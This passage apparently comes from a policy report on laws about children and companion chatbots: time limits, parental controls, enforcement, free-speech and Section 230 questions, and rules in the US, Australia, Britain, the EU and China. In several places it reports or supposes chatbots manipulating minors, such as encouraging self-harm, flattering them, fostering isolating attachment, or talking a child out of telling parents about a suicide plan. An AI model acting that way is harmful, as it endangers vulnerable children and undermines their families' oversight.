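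The evidence on time limits is indirect because it comes from games and social media. Limits seem to help people who follow them. In a Canadian trial published in 2024, Christopher Davis and Gary Goldfield studied 220 distressed students aged 17 to 25. Those who cut social media on their phones to about an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than those who didn't. But the students had volunteered for the study, so the result may not apply to teenagers whose chatbot cuts them off.

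Getting people to follow a time limit is hard. In 2023, TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes but let them enter a passcode to continue. Internal documents made public in a lawsuit by Kentucky showed that average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. From 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed 7 billion hours of play and found no drop in heavy gaming, though their data didn't show which players were minors.

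California's limit should work better than TikTok's because a child can't lift it. But the two-hour limit applies only to chatbots under one operator's control, so a child can switch to another company's app. The law also sets no minimum length for the break before a new session begins.

Another weakness is that the limit counts every kind of use. A pupil who revises with ChatGPT for two hours uses up the day's allowance, while one who spends 20 minutes a night confiding in a character never reaches it. In the British trial, attachment grew with only five to ten minutes of use a day. A time limit is a reasonable protection against lost sleep and extreme use, such as the nearly four hours a day alleged in the Raine case, but a poor one against attachment. Operators should also make sure that it never cuts off a child during a crisis.

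### Parental controls

Many opponents of fixed limits would let parents set them instead. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that parental controls accommodate differences between families better than bans or legal time limits. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. She wants parents to have controls on time, privacy and content that are easy to find and understand.

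Her point about families is right, since a two-hour limit may be too generous for an 11-year-old and too strict for a 17-year-old. But few parents use parental controls. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive told senators that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's supervision tools. The app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States. The Washington Post reported that month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had supervision switched on by late 2022. Comparable figures for chatbots don't seem to be public.

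Adam's Law handles low uptake of parental controls well. The strict settings stay in place unless a parent links an account, so a child is protected even if the parent is busy or has never heard of the app. Operators must promote the controls, which must let parents block access entirely for a child under 16. By 2028, operators must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The strict settings give teenagers a reason to ask a parent to link an account, but also to claim to be 18.

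### Shutting minors out

Some companies have decided to exclude minors rather than redesign their products for them. Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended their access to open-ended chat by 25 November 2025 and offered them guided interactive stories instead. In January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

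Neither company seems to have published figures on where those teenagers went. Some may have stopped, and others may have given a false age, switched to another companion app or started role-playing with a general-purpose chatbot. Pornography sites provide an indirect comparison. After American states began requiring age checks, David Lang and colleagues found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for one that didn't rose by 48%. The ban protects Character.AI more than teenagers if they leave for an app with weaker safeguards.

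Exclusion could harm isolated teenagers most. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the children who preferred the friendlier chatbot had poorer relationships, and for some a companion may be the only listener they trust. Losing a companion can hurt, and De Freitas and colleagues found that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. Namvarpour and colleagues also found distress among teenagers over platform changes and interruptions.

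Supporters of exclusion can reply that grief at losing a product shows how strong the attachment was, not that the product was good for the child. Isolated teenagers also have the fewest people around to notice if a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Kirk and colleagues found no gain in wellbeing from a month of warm conversation in their trial. Brewster and colleagues found in their tests that companion apps handled emergencies far worse than general-purpose chatbots. A lonely teenager who loses Character.AI can still ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice.

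The reply is convincing for new users of apps that sell little except a relationship. It is weaker for teenagers who are already attached, and weakest for general-purpose chatbots, where exclusion would also take away help with schoolwork. How a company ends access matters for attached teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users take their data with them and giving them emotional and technical support when they leave. A company could give several weeks' notice, reduce access gradually, and use the last conversations to help each teenager find a person to talk to.

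## Who enforces the rules, and the legal challenges to them

In the United States, a state prosecutor, an injured child's family or a federal agency could enforce limits on a chatbot's memory or flattery. Companies can argue that the Constitution or a federal statute protects them, and Congress could override some of the state laws.

### What prosecutors can collect

Section 21816 of Adam's Law, in the text CalMatters publishes, allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The state attorney general, district attorneys, and some county and city lawyers can sue. The law expressly lets only the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to change the product. Penalties go to the office that brought the case, or to a state enforcement fund if the attorney general brought it. This helps pay for enforcement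 but also gives prosecutors a reason to prefer cases with many affected children.

Penalties are counted per child, so faults that affect many children are expensive. If an operator negligently left memory switched on for 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. If its chatbot encouraged one child to self-harm, the maximum would be $5,000, or $15,000 if the violation was intentional. The penalties should therefore deter companies from choosing the wrong default settings, but they do little to prevent rare but terrible replies.

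New York's S9051B allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. For a chatbot that flatters the same child in 40 messages, the maximum could be $25,000 if the court counts the messages together, or $1 million if it counts each one separately.

### When a family can sue under Adam's Law

California also gives families a private right of action, meaning that the child, or a parent or guardian on the child's behalf, can sue under the law without waiting for the state. They must show that the operator broke one of five groups of duties and that the child suffered actual harm as a result.

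| Families and prosecutors can sue over | Only prosecutors can sue over |
|---|---|
| The crisis protocol | Determining users' ages |
| Usage reminders and other protective design | Risk assessments and audits |
| Default limits on memory, notifications and time | Advertising and the sale of children's data |
| Notices that the chatbot is AI | Keeping records after serious self-harm |
| Reasonable measures against the 14 listed behaviours | Controls that are easy to use, and a way for outsiders to report incidents |

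Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which California courts generally define as distress that an ordinary, reasonable person couldn't cope with. A child who became somewhat lonelier would probably not qualify. Families who win can recover their actual losses and legal fees, and can ask for an injunction. Earlier drafts also allowed punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the loss it caused, but the final section doesn't mention them.

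The statute helps families because they can point to the breach of a specific duty, such as keeping notifications off, instead of proving that the whole product was defective. They still have to prove that the breach caused the harm, which is the hardest part of the existing lawsuits too.

These duties bind only operators that admit children, so a family apparently can't sue under Adam's Law if a company bars minors but their child gets past its weak age check. Only a prosecutor could sue, over the age check. The law also has no provision for parents' claims for their own loss when a child dies, so parents in the Raines' position would have to use California's general rules on wrongful death and on claims that survive the victim's death.

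Those older routes remain available because section 21817 adds the new remedies to existing ones. California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That could help a family whose child used a companion chatbot that had no crisis protocol, since they could claim the $1,000 without putting a dollar figure on the harm.

A company's terms of service can still keep a family out of court by requiring private arbitration. A Texas mother told senators in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100. In November 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced a bill to stop such clauses from binding minors harmed online (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The law professor Myriam Gilles told their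 subcommittee that a right to sue which ends in secret arbitration is "a right in name only". Her example was the gaming platform Roblox, but her point also applies to section 21816, which does not mention arbitration.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement, enforce age limits and use what children tell the chatbots. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing the companies of breaking the law.

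The FTC's inquiry was still under way in July 2026, according to *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings since. This isn't unusual, as its similar study of social media and video services ran from December 2020 until the report came out in September 2024. But chatbots change several times a year, so a report in 2029 would mostly describe products that no longer exist.

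State attorneys general have moved faster. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, while Florida and a group of eight other states have sued OpenAI. These suits rest largely on general consumer-protection laws, so the states didn't have to wait for the chatbot statutes that take effect in 2027. A state also hasn't agreed to any terms of service, so an arbitration clause doesn't bind it. But a deception case depends on what the company promised, so an operator that promised parents nothing would be harder to sue on these grounds. The new statutes matter most for such operators.

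### What happened to claims and chats when Character.AI failed

A penalty or verdict has little effect if the company can't pay it. Futurism reported that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million. The sale still needed court approval.

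Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company. Families must instead file their claims with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and those with unsecured claims share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. A single large verdict over a child's death could exceed the price the company sells for. Families who have already settled may be creditors if the company still owes them money. States can usually continue a case to stop unlawful conduct, but they can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy process.

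A court order normally lets the buyer take the platform free of the old company's debts. The buyer would be liable for harm that its own chatbot causes later, but usually not for what happened in 2023. Other defendants who can pay are therefore important, such as Google in the Garcia case. Adam's Law doesn't require operators to carry insurance, though many of the smaller companion apps would be no better able to pay than Character.AI.

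User chats are also an asset that a company can sell. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports the states' objection to one such sale. If a sale would break the company's own privacy policy, federal bankruptcy law requires an independent ombudsman to examine it and a judge to approve it. But many policies allow a transfer when the business changes hands, which weakens this protection considerably.

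Character.AI says that its service will keep running and that users' data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. That is a good result for most children, who never agreed to let a buyer have their private conversations. But the exception depends on the company knowing who is under 18, so the data of a child who gave a false age may be transferred too.

It also leaves open what happens to the children's records that stay behind. If the company deletes them all, a family that discovers a harmful conversation next year will have no evidence. Courts can order a company to preserve records for pending cases, but they can't identify cases that haven't begun. Adam's Law will require operators to keep certain self-harm records for three years from July 2027, but it doesn't specify who must keep them after a sale or a closure. Having an independent custodian hold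 a sealed copy would protect both the children's privacy and later claims.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech or a product?

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech without a strong reason. If a chatbot's replies count as speech, it is harder for families to win their lawsuits and for states to defend their laws. Both are much easier if the chatbot is simply a product, like a car.

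In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, the first judge to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech, ruled on a request by Character.AI and Google to dismiss Megan Garcia's case. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she held that Character.AI could invoke the First Amendment rights of its users, who may have a right to receive what the chatbot produces.

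On product liability, the judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in it, such as missing age checks, but not for those about ideas or expressions within it. The judge let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. This was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement in January 2026 ended the case before an appeal court could review it. The ruling didn't establish that chatbots have no free-speech protection, although some headlines implied that it did. No higher court seems to have settled the point, and the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco are likely to raise it next.

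Companies can reasonably argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech, because engineers choose how it should talk much as the makers of a video game choose its dialogue. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that minors have speech rights of their own. The court also dismissed studies linking the games to aggression because they showed correlation, not cause. Most of the evidence on chatbots and adolescents has the same weakness.

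The families can answer that nobody at the company chose the sentence that hurt their child, or even knew of it. They can also base claims on features that express nothing, such as a missing alarm or a failure to end a session. "Both" therefore seems the best answer. The hard cases will be those where the harmful feature is the conversation itself.

The same division helps to predict which parts of the state laws are safest:

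- **Time limits, notifications and memory.** These apply whatever the chatbot talks about. A court would probably ask only whether they serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.
- **Notices that the chatbot is AI.** Courts often allow rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their products.
- **Bans on romance, flattery or personal opinions.** These depend on what the chatbot says, so a court that treats replies as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state would need a compelling reason and the least restrictive means of serving it.

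New York's ban on personal opinions looks the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it is broad, vague and hard to connect to a specific harm. A ban on encouraging a child to self-harm should be far easier to defend. Adam's Law is severable, so if a court struck down one rule, the others could stay in force.

Age checks raise a separate issue because they burden adults. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. The six-justice majority applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more demanding strict scrutiny, because the state may keep such material from minors and the law burdened adults only incidentally. Senator Ted Cruz cited the ruling in support of a federal bill on pornography sites, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

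The ruling gives chatbot laws only limited support. Texas restricted material that minors have no right to see, but most of what a chatbot produces, such as explanations of chemistry or advice about friends, is lawful for a child to read. A court could therefore apply a stricter test to a law requiring chatbots to check users' ages. California's best argument would be that its law lets children keep using chatbots, with protections.

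No court seems to have ruled on whether a companion chatbot law is constitutional. The closest case concerns California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, whose age standard Adam's Law borrows. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of that law in place but blocked a rule on displaying "like" counts. It declined to rule on the age checks because they hadn't yet taken effect. The age checks and the main chatbot laws take effect in 2027, so a challenge is more likely then.

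### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, so it could block both a family's negligence claim and a penalty under Adam's Law.

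Section 230's protection applies only to information from "another" provider, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Unlike a search engine, which points to pages that other people wrote, a chatbot composes new replies, so its operator seems at least partly responsible for creating them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that generated text goes beyond what the law protects, and the two politicians who wrote the law have said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

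The opposing argument is that a model's words come from other people's text and respond to the user's request. The argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes or closely summarises a source. It is weak for a reply such as "Please do, my sweet king", which a chatbot, not an earlier author, wrote to Sewell Setzer.

Section 230 is harder to apply to Character.AI than to ChatGPT because users wrote many of Character.AI's characters and could edit the replies. The law could protect the company from claims about a character description a user wrote, or a line a user rewrote, without covering what the model generated from them.

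Families may also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after a car crash killed their sons, because their claim concerned Snap's own feature and not anybody's message. Claims about a chatbot's memory, missing alerts or time limits fit that reasoning well. Character.AI didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss the Garcia case, so the ruling there leaves open whether the law would block such claims.

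### What the federal bills would require

Congress worked on several bills about children and chatbots in 2026. The three below would do most to change how children use them.

| Bill | What chatbots would have to do | Effect on state law | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Offer parental controls and safeguards for minors | Allows stricter state laws | Passed the House, 29 June |
| CHATBOT Act | Require family accounts under 13 and parental consent from 13 to 17 | As introduced, displaces only conflicting laws and allows greater protection | Passed a Senate committee, 5 August |
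| GUARD Act | Verify ages and exclude minors from AI companions | Keeps laws that are at least as protective | Passed a Senate committee, 30 April |

The House passed the KIDS Act, a large online safety package that deals only in small part with chatbots, by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, explains that the House left out a "duty of care", a general obligation to prevent harm that several senators consider essential. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a compromise changed the bill to permit stricter state laws, and quotes Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, calling it "a floor, not the ceiling".

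The *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let parents use a family account to read their child's conversations, limit time, switch off notifications and decide how long the chatbot may use what the child has told it. The strictest settings would apply by default. The FTC would enforce the act, and state attorneys general could sue over the rules on accounts and consent. According to Cruz, the committee's chairman, the version the committee approved also requires reasonable efforts to stop obscene material and encouragement of suicide, referrals to crisis services, and an alert to parents with a linked account.

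The bill as introduced covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. That would include ChatGPT but probably not Snapchat's My AI, because Snapchat is mainly a messaging service. State laws that exempt embedded chatbots have much the same gap.

The committee advanced three other bills that day (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The Kids Online Safety Act is mostly about social media, games and messaging, and contains the duty of care missing from the House package. The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would require a study and a plan. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot keeps and uses their conversations. Cruz wanted to let parents allow longer memory, for example for learning a language, while Senator Maria Cantwell warned that unlimited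 memory put children at risk. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) says the committee weakened or removed several provisions, including the private right of action.

The U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026) is the harshest measure. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing affection, engaging with a user's emotional disclosures, or presenting itself as a lasting character. On the day the act took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Parents couldn't consent on a child's behalf. Each violation could carry a fine of up to $250,000. The same maximum would apply to the separate crime of offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it draws minors into sexual conduct or pushes them towards suicide.

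The definition might cover ChatGPT, which engages with emotional disclosures. OpenAI would then have to bar minors or remove that ability from the version they use, which could lead to the bare refusals that child-welfare practitioners criticised.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

EFF opposes both the CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act. Mullin argues that the CHATBOT Act would force every company to build the same monitoring system, treat a 17-year-old like an eight-year-old, and create an archive of intimate conversations that hackers or hostile relatives will want. The bill doesn't require companies to check ages, but it would hold them responsible if they should have known that a user was a minor. Mullin expects companies to demand identity documents or face scans to protect themselves from liability.

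The sponsors see parental control as the purpose of the bill. *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*, from Senator Schatz's office, says "parents—not algorithms" should be in charge. The bill's text answers some of the criticism. Parents of teenagers can consent without opening a family account, companies don't have to demand a government document to confirm that consent, and they can't use data collected for compliance for anything else. The bill as introduced also doesn't require a permanent archive, although Mullin suggests it does.

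The objection to transcripts is still strong, because alerting a parent is riskier when the parent can read everything. Crisis alerts would give parents the most urgent information without the full transcript. The prediction about age checks is also plausible, since a company facing penalties will rarely rely on a birthday the user types in. Mullin's alternative, that the FTC should use existing law, is less convincing because the main federal law on children's privacy protects only those under 13, and Adam Raine was 16.

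EFF accepts that senators narrowed the GUARD Act but says the bill could still cover a customer service chatbot that responds kindly to an angry caller. This worry seems exaggerated, because the text excludes chatbots that can't go beyond a narrow purpose. EFF makes a stronger case that the fines will lead small developers to shut out minors, and that some isolated teenagers use AI companions to practise talking to people.

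Supporters reply that the harms "aren't hypothetical", in the words of Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, who also praises the bill's "sharp teeth" (quoted by Representative Moore's office, 2026). The bill declares that protecting children from these companions is a compelling governmental interest, the term used in the strict scrutiny test. A court would still ask for evidence, and ask why a ban was necessary when California had chosen limits.

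### One national rule or many state ones

Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. This is a real problem because California lets a parent turn on a chatbot's memory and New York doesn't, so a company must build two versions or give everyone the stricter one. If everyone gets the stricter version, New York's legislature in effect decides what a child in Texas can use. A national law would also protect children in the many states without a chatbot law.

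The main argument for state rules is that states can act faster than Congress. The Senate passed an earlier Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. California replaced part of its first chatbot law within a year. Different state rules also let researchers compare results, which is useful because nobody knows whether a two-hour limit or a ban on memory works.

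Only a federal ceiling would solve the companies' problem, because a floor would leave the stricter state laws in place. But a weak ceiling would cancel protections that states have already passed. A better compromise would be to standardise the technical parts nationally, such as age signals and the format of incident reports, and let states add limits on what chatbots may do.

Bills about AI in general are the greater threat to the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump warned states against regulating AI, but they continued to do so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). His order called for a national law that would displace many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of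 state laws* (2026). Days later, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) described talks in which the administration offered to support children's online safety laws in return for blocking state AI rules. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI rules, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress could therefore pass a children's bill that leaves Adam's Law alone and a general AI bill that displaces it, unless the general bill contains a clear exception.

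None of these bills seems to have become law by early December 2026. Senators were hoping to pass a measure on child sexual exploitation as part of the annual defence bill, but that measure concerns lawsuits against online platforms and sets no rules for companion chatbots. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then will have to start again.

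## Rules in Australia, Britain, the European Union and China

While Congress debates a national rule, regulators in other countries have acted against companion chatbots, mostly under existing powers. Australia's online safety regulator questioned four companies, Britain's opened an investigation into one, and Italy's data protection authority fined another. China went further and wrote detailed national rules for chatbots that offer emotional interaction.

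### Australia's industry codes

In Australia, trade associations draft codes for online services, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers and enforces them. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), the Commissioner registered three codes on age-restricted material in June 2025 and six more in September. The six took effect on 9 March 2026. The codes require operators to prevent chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with minors or encouraging them to harm themselves, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

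The code that applies depends on the service. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) places social media services with companion features under the social media code. Many other chatbots count as "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps, according to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) puts general-purpose services in that category in the lowest risk tier without an assessment, but operators of some riskier services must assess their own risk. Companion features need a separate risk assessment, even if the rest of the app is harmless.

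MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) reports that Australians have had to prove their age to use such services since 9 March. The requirement is probably narrower in practice than it sounds, because the codes behind it cover only sexual, violent and self-harm material. A chatbot that avoided those subjects could still comply while encouraging attachment, for example by telling a 13-year-old every night that nobody else understands her. A company that defies a direction to comply with a code faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

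### What four companies changed

Before the codes took effect, the regulator had used a different power. On 16 October 2025, it sent legal notices requiring Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they were meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. The expectations aren't binding, but eSafety says a company that doesn't answer a notice can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. At November 2026 exchange rates, about two months of maximum penalties would exceed the $32 million bid for Character.AI's platform.

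eSafety found from the answers, published in March 2026, that none of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on what users said about themselves. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi also failed to direct users to crisis support when self-harm came up.

All four companies then made or promised changes. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed chat from its under-18 version. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Chai ended free access to its companions, and Nomi committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality".

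This is the best evidence so far that questions from a regulator can change companion products without a fine. The evidence is weaker for Character.AI, which announced its worldwide ban on open-ended chat for minors only 13 days after the notice, when it also faced American lawsuits and a federal inquiry. Nomi had only made a promise, and Chai's subscription doesn't check age. The subscription will deter children who have no way to pay, but a 15-year-old with a bank card could get through.

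eSafety doesn't seem to have fined any companion company under the new codes. They have applied for only nine months, too short a time to judge whether the age checks work.

### Australia's duty of care

The Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, will replace the codes. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) confirms that the act covers AI chatbots. The act requires companies to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would start the duty a year after royal assent. If the final act kept that timetable, the codes will remain the main rules until late 2027.

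The draft required operators to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase from Australian workplace safety law. An operator has to weigh how likely and how serious a harm is, what it knows or ought to know, and which precautions are available. It then considers cost, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". An operator would therefore find it hard to justify rejecting a precaution just because it is expensive if it might prevent a child's death.

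Operators would also have to assess their risks in writing every year and before any change that could create new ones. They would have to record how well they expected each safeguard to work and why, keep the assessment for six years, and give it to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request. The Commissioner could specify the benchmarks to use. California's Adam's Law leaves that choice to operators and doesn't require them to send the assessment to the state. But the Australian draft didn't require approval before release, and its core duties didn't include a crisis protocol.

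*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) confirms that the act as passed requires annual written assessments. In October, the House had also added an amendment on attachment. It covers chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also fosters a child's dependence "in place of human relationships" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House*, 2026). Children may still use chatbots (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*).

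Because the test requires both parts, a warm reply alone wouldn't meet it. This avoids some of the problems with New York's broad ban on chatbots that seem human. But the second part could be hard to prove, because even studies that followed users for a year couldn't establish that chatbots displaced their friends. A regulator would do better to rely on what the chatbot wrote, such as messages urging a child to stay home and talk to it.

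To get the bill through the Senate, the government agreed to raise the maximum penalty. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports the new maximum as A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, so the fixed sum would matter more to most makers of small companion apps. The deal also gave Australians a private right of action.

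The American ambassador, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. He has a point about the breadth of the duty, since the draft let a minister add to the list of harms. His objection is weaker against the parts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, which the draft named. The opposition leader has promised to repeal the act if his party wins in 2028, so the duty's future may be in doubt again before companies have much experience of it.

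### The gaps in Britain's Online Safety Act

Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for services where people share content or search for it, and a private conversation with a chatbot fits neither description well. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the communications regulator Ofcom, explains which chatbots the act covers. According to RPC's summary, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the act covers a chatbot only if it works as a user-to-user service or a search service, or publishes pornography.

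Character.AI probably falls within the act because its users share characters with each other, and ChatGPT's web search could bring at least that feature within it. A companion that talks privately with one child, never searches the web and avoids pornography would fall outside the act, even if it regularly discussed suicide with the child. Parliament surely didn't intend this. In November 2025 the Ofcom official Mark Bunting described the regulator's approach to chatbots as "case by case", according to *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025).

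Operators covered by the act must assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risks to them. They must protect children from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom's codes also recommend directing children to support at certain points, though they don't set out a crisis protocol like those in American state laws. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

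Ofcom's clearest way to regulate companion apps is through rules on pornography. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, whose character chatbot had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom is examining whether Novi used "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornographic material. It doesn't seem to have announced a final decision. Even a fine would settle little about emotional reliance, because the investigation concerns sexual content.

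The government moved to close part of the gap on 16 February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) describes a plan to bring all chatbot providers under the act's duties on illegal content. The plan followed an outcry over a chatbot that made sexualised images, including some of children. Ofcom could investigate that case because the chatbot was part of a social media platform, but it might not have been able to investigate the same tool sold on its own.

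Duties on illegal content would help with the worst conversations, because encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in Britain. They wouldn't cover flattery, romance or pressure to keep chatting, which are legal, and they might not always cover encouragement of suicide either. Many crimes require intent, which a chatbot can't have, so the act makes companies consider the intent of whoever controls the bot. An operator that carelessly let its chatbot encourage self-harm might not have intended it. A duty to protect children from harmful content, whether or not it was illegal, would avoid the question of intent.

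The plan had been announced but did not bind operators. Ofcom doesn't seem to have taken any action under the promised duties by December 2026. Eight in ten British children now use chatbots, according to research that Ofcom published on 24 November and lists in its *Safety technology*. Some use them for companionship.

### What European Union law reaches

The European Union has no law specifically for companion chatbots. The nearest provision is Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An example in the European Commission's guidelines is an AI toy that encourages children to complete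 increasingly dangerous challenges.

Because the effect is enough, a regulator needn't prove that the company meant to exploit anyone, but it must still link the chatbot to a change in behaviour and then to significant harm. The case would be strong against a chatbot that talked a child out of telling his parents about a suicide plan, but much harder to make against one that gradually made him lonelier. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None seems to have used the ban against a companion chatbot yet.

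Ordinary AI companions aren't on the EU's AI Act list of high-risk uses, so their makers don't have to pass the act's checks before release. The act contains no crisis protocol. Since August 2026, operators have had to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. It defines a platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public. A chatbot's reply to one child doesn't do that, although a public library of user-made characters might. The act could also cover a chatbot as a search engine. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, far above the 45 million at which search engines can face the act's strictest duties. Those duties include assessing risks to minors every year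 and paying for an independent audit. A dedicated companion with a few million users would fall far below that threshold.

In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agreed. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can formally propose such a law. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, and had planned to propose it in late 2026.

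### Italy's action against Replika

Regulators have applied data protection law to a companion app sooner than the EU's newer laws. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika claimed to exclude minors but asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. It didn't block users even when they said they were children.

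In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that in 2023 the company had no valid legal basis for processing the data, an inadequate privacy notice and no age check. The authority also tested the age check that Luka had since added to Replika and found it deficient.

The case shows that a regulator can act without a chatbot law, since nearly every companion chatbot has to process personal data. But more than two years after the order, Replika still didn't have an age check that satisfied the authority. Data protection law also protects children only indirectly. A company could have a perfect privacy notice and a lawful reason to use a child's messages, and its chatbot could still give the child dangerous advice.

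### China's rules as drafted

China's earlier AI rules dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, as IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains, and gave little guidance on human-like chatbots. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft measures for them. The draft covered services offered to the public in mainland China, but not companies' internal tools or products for users abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

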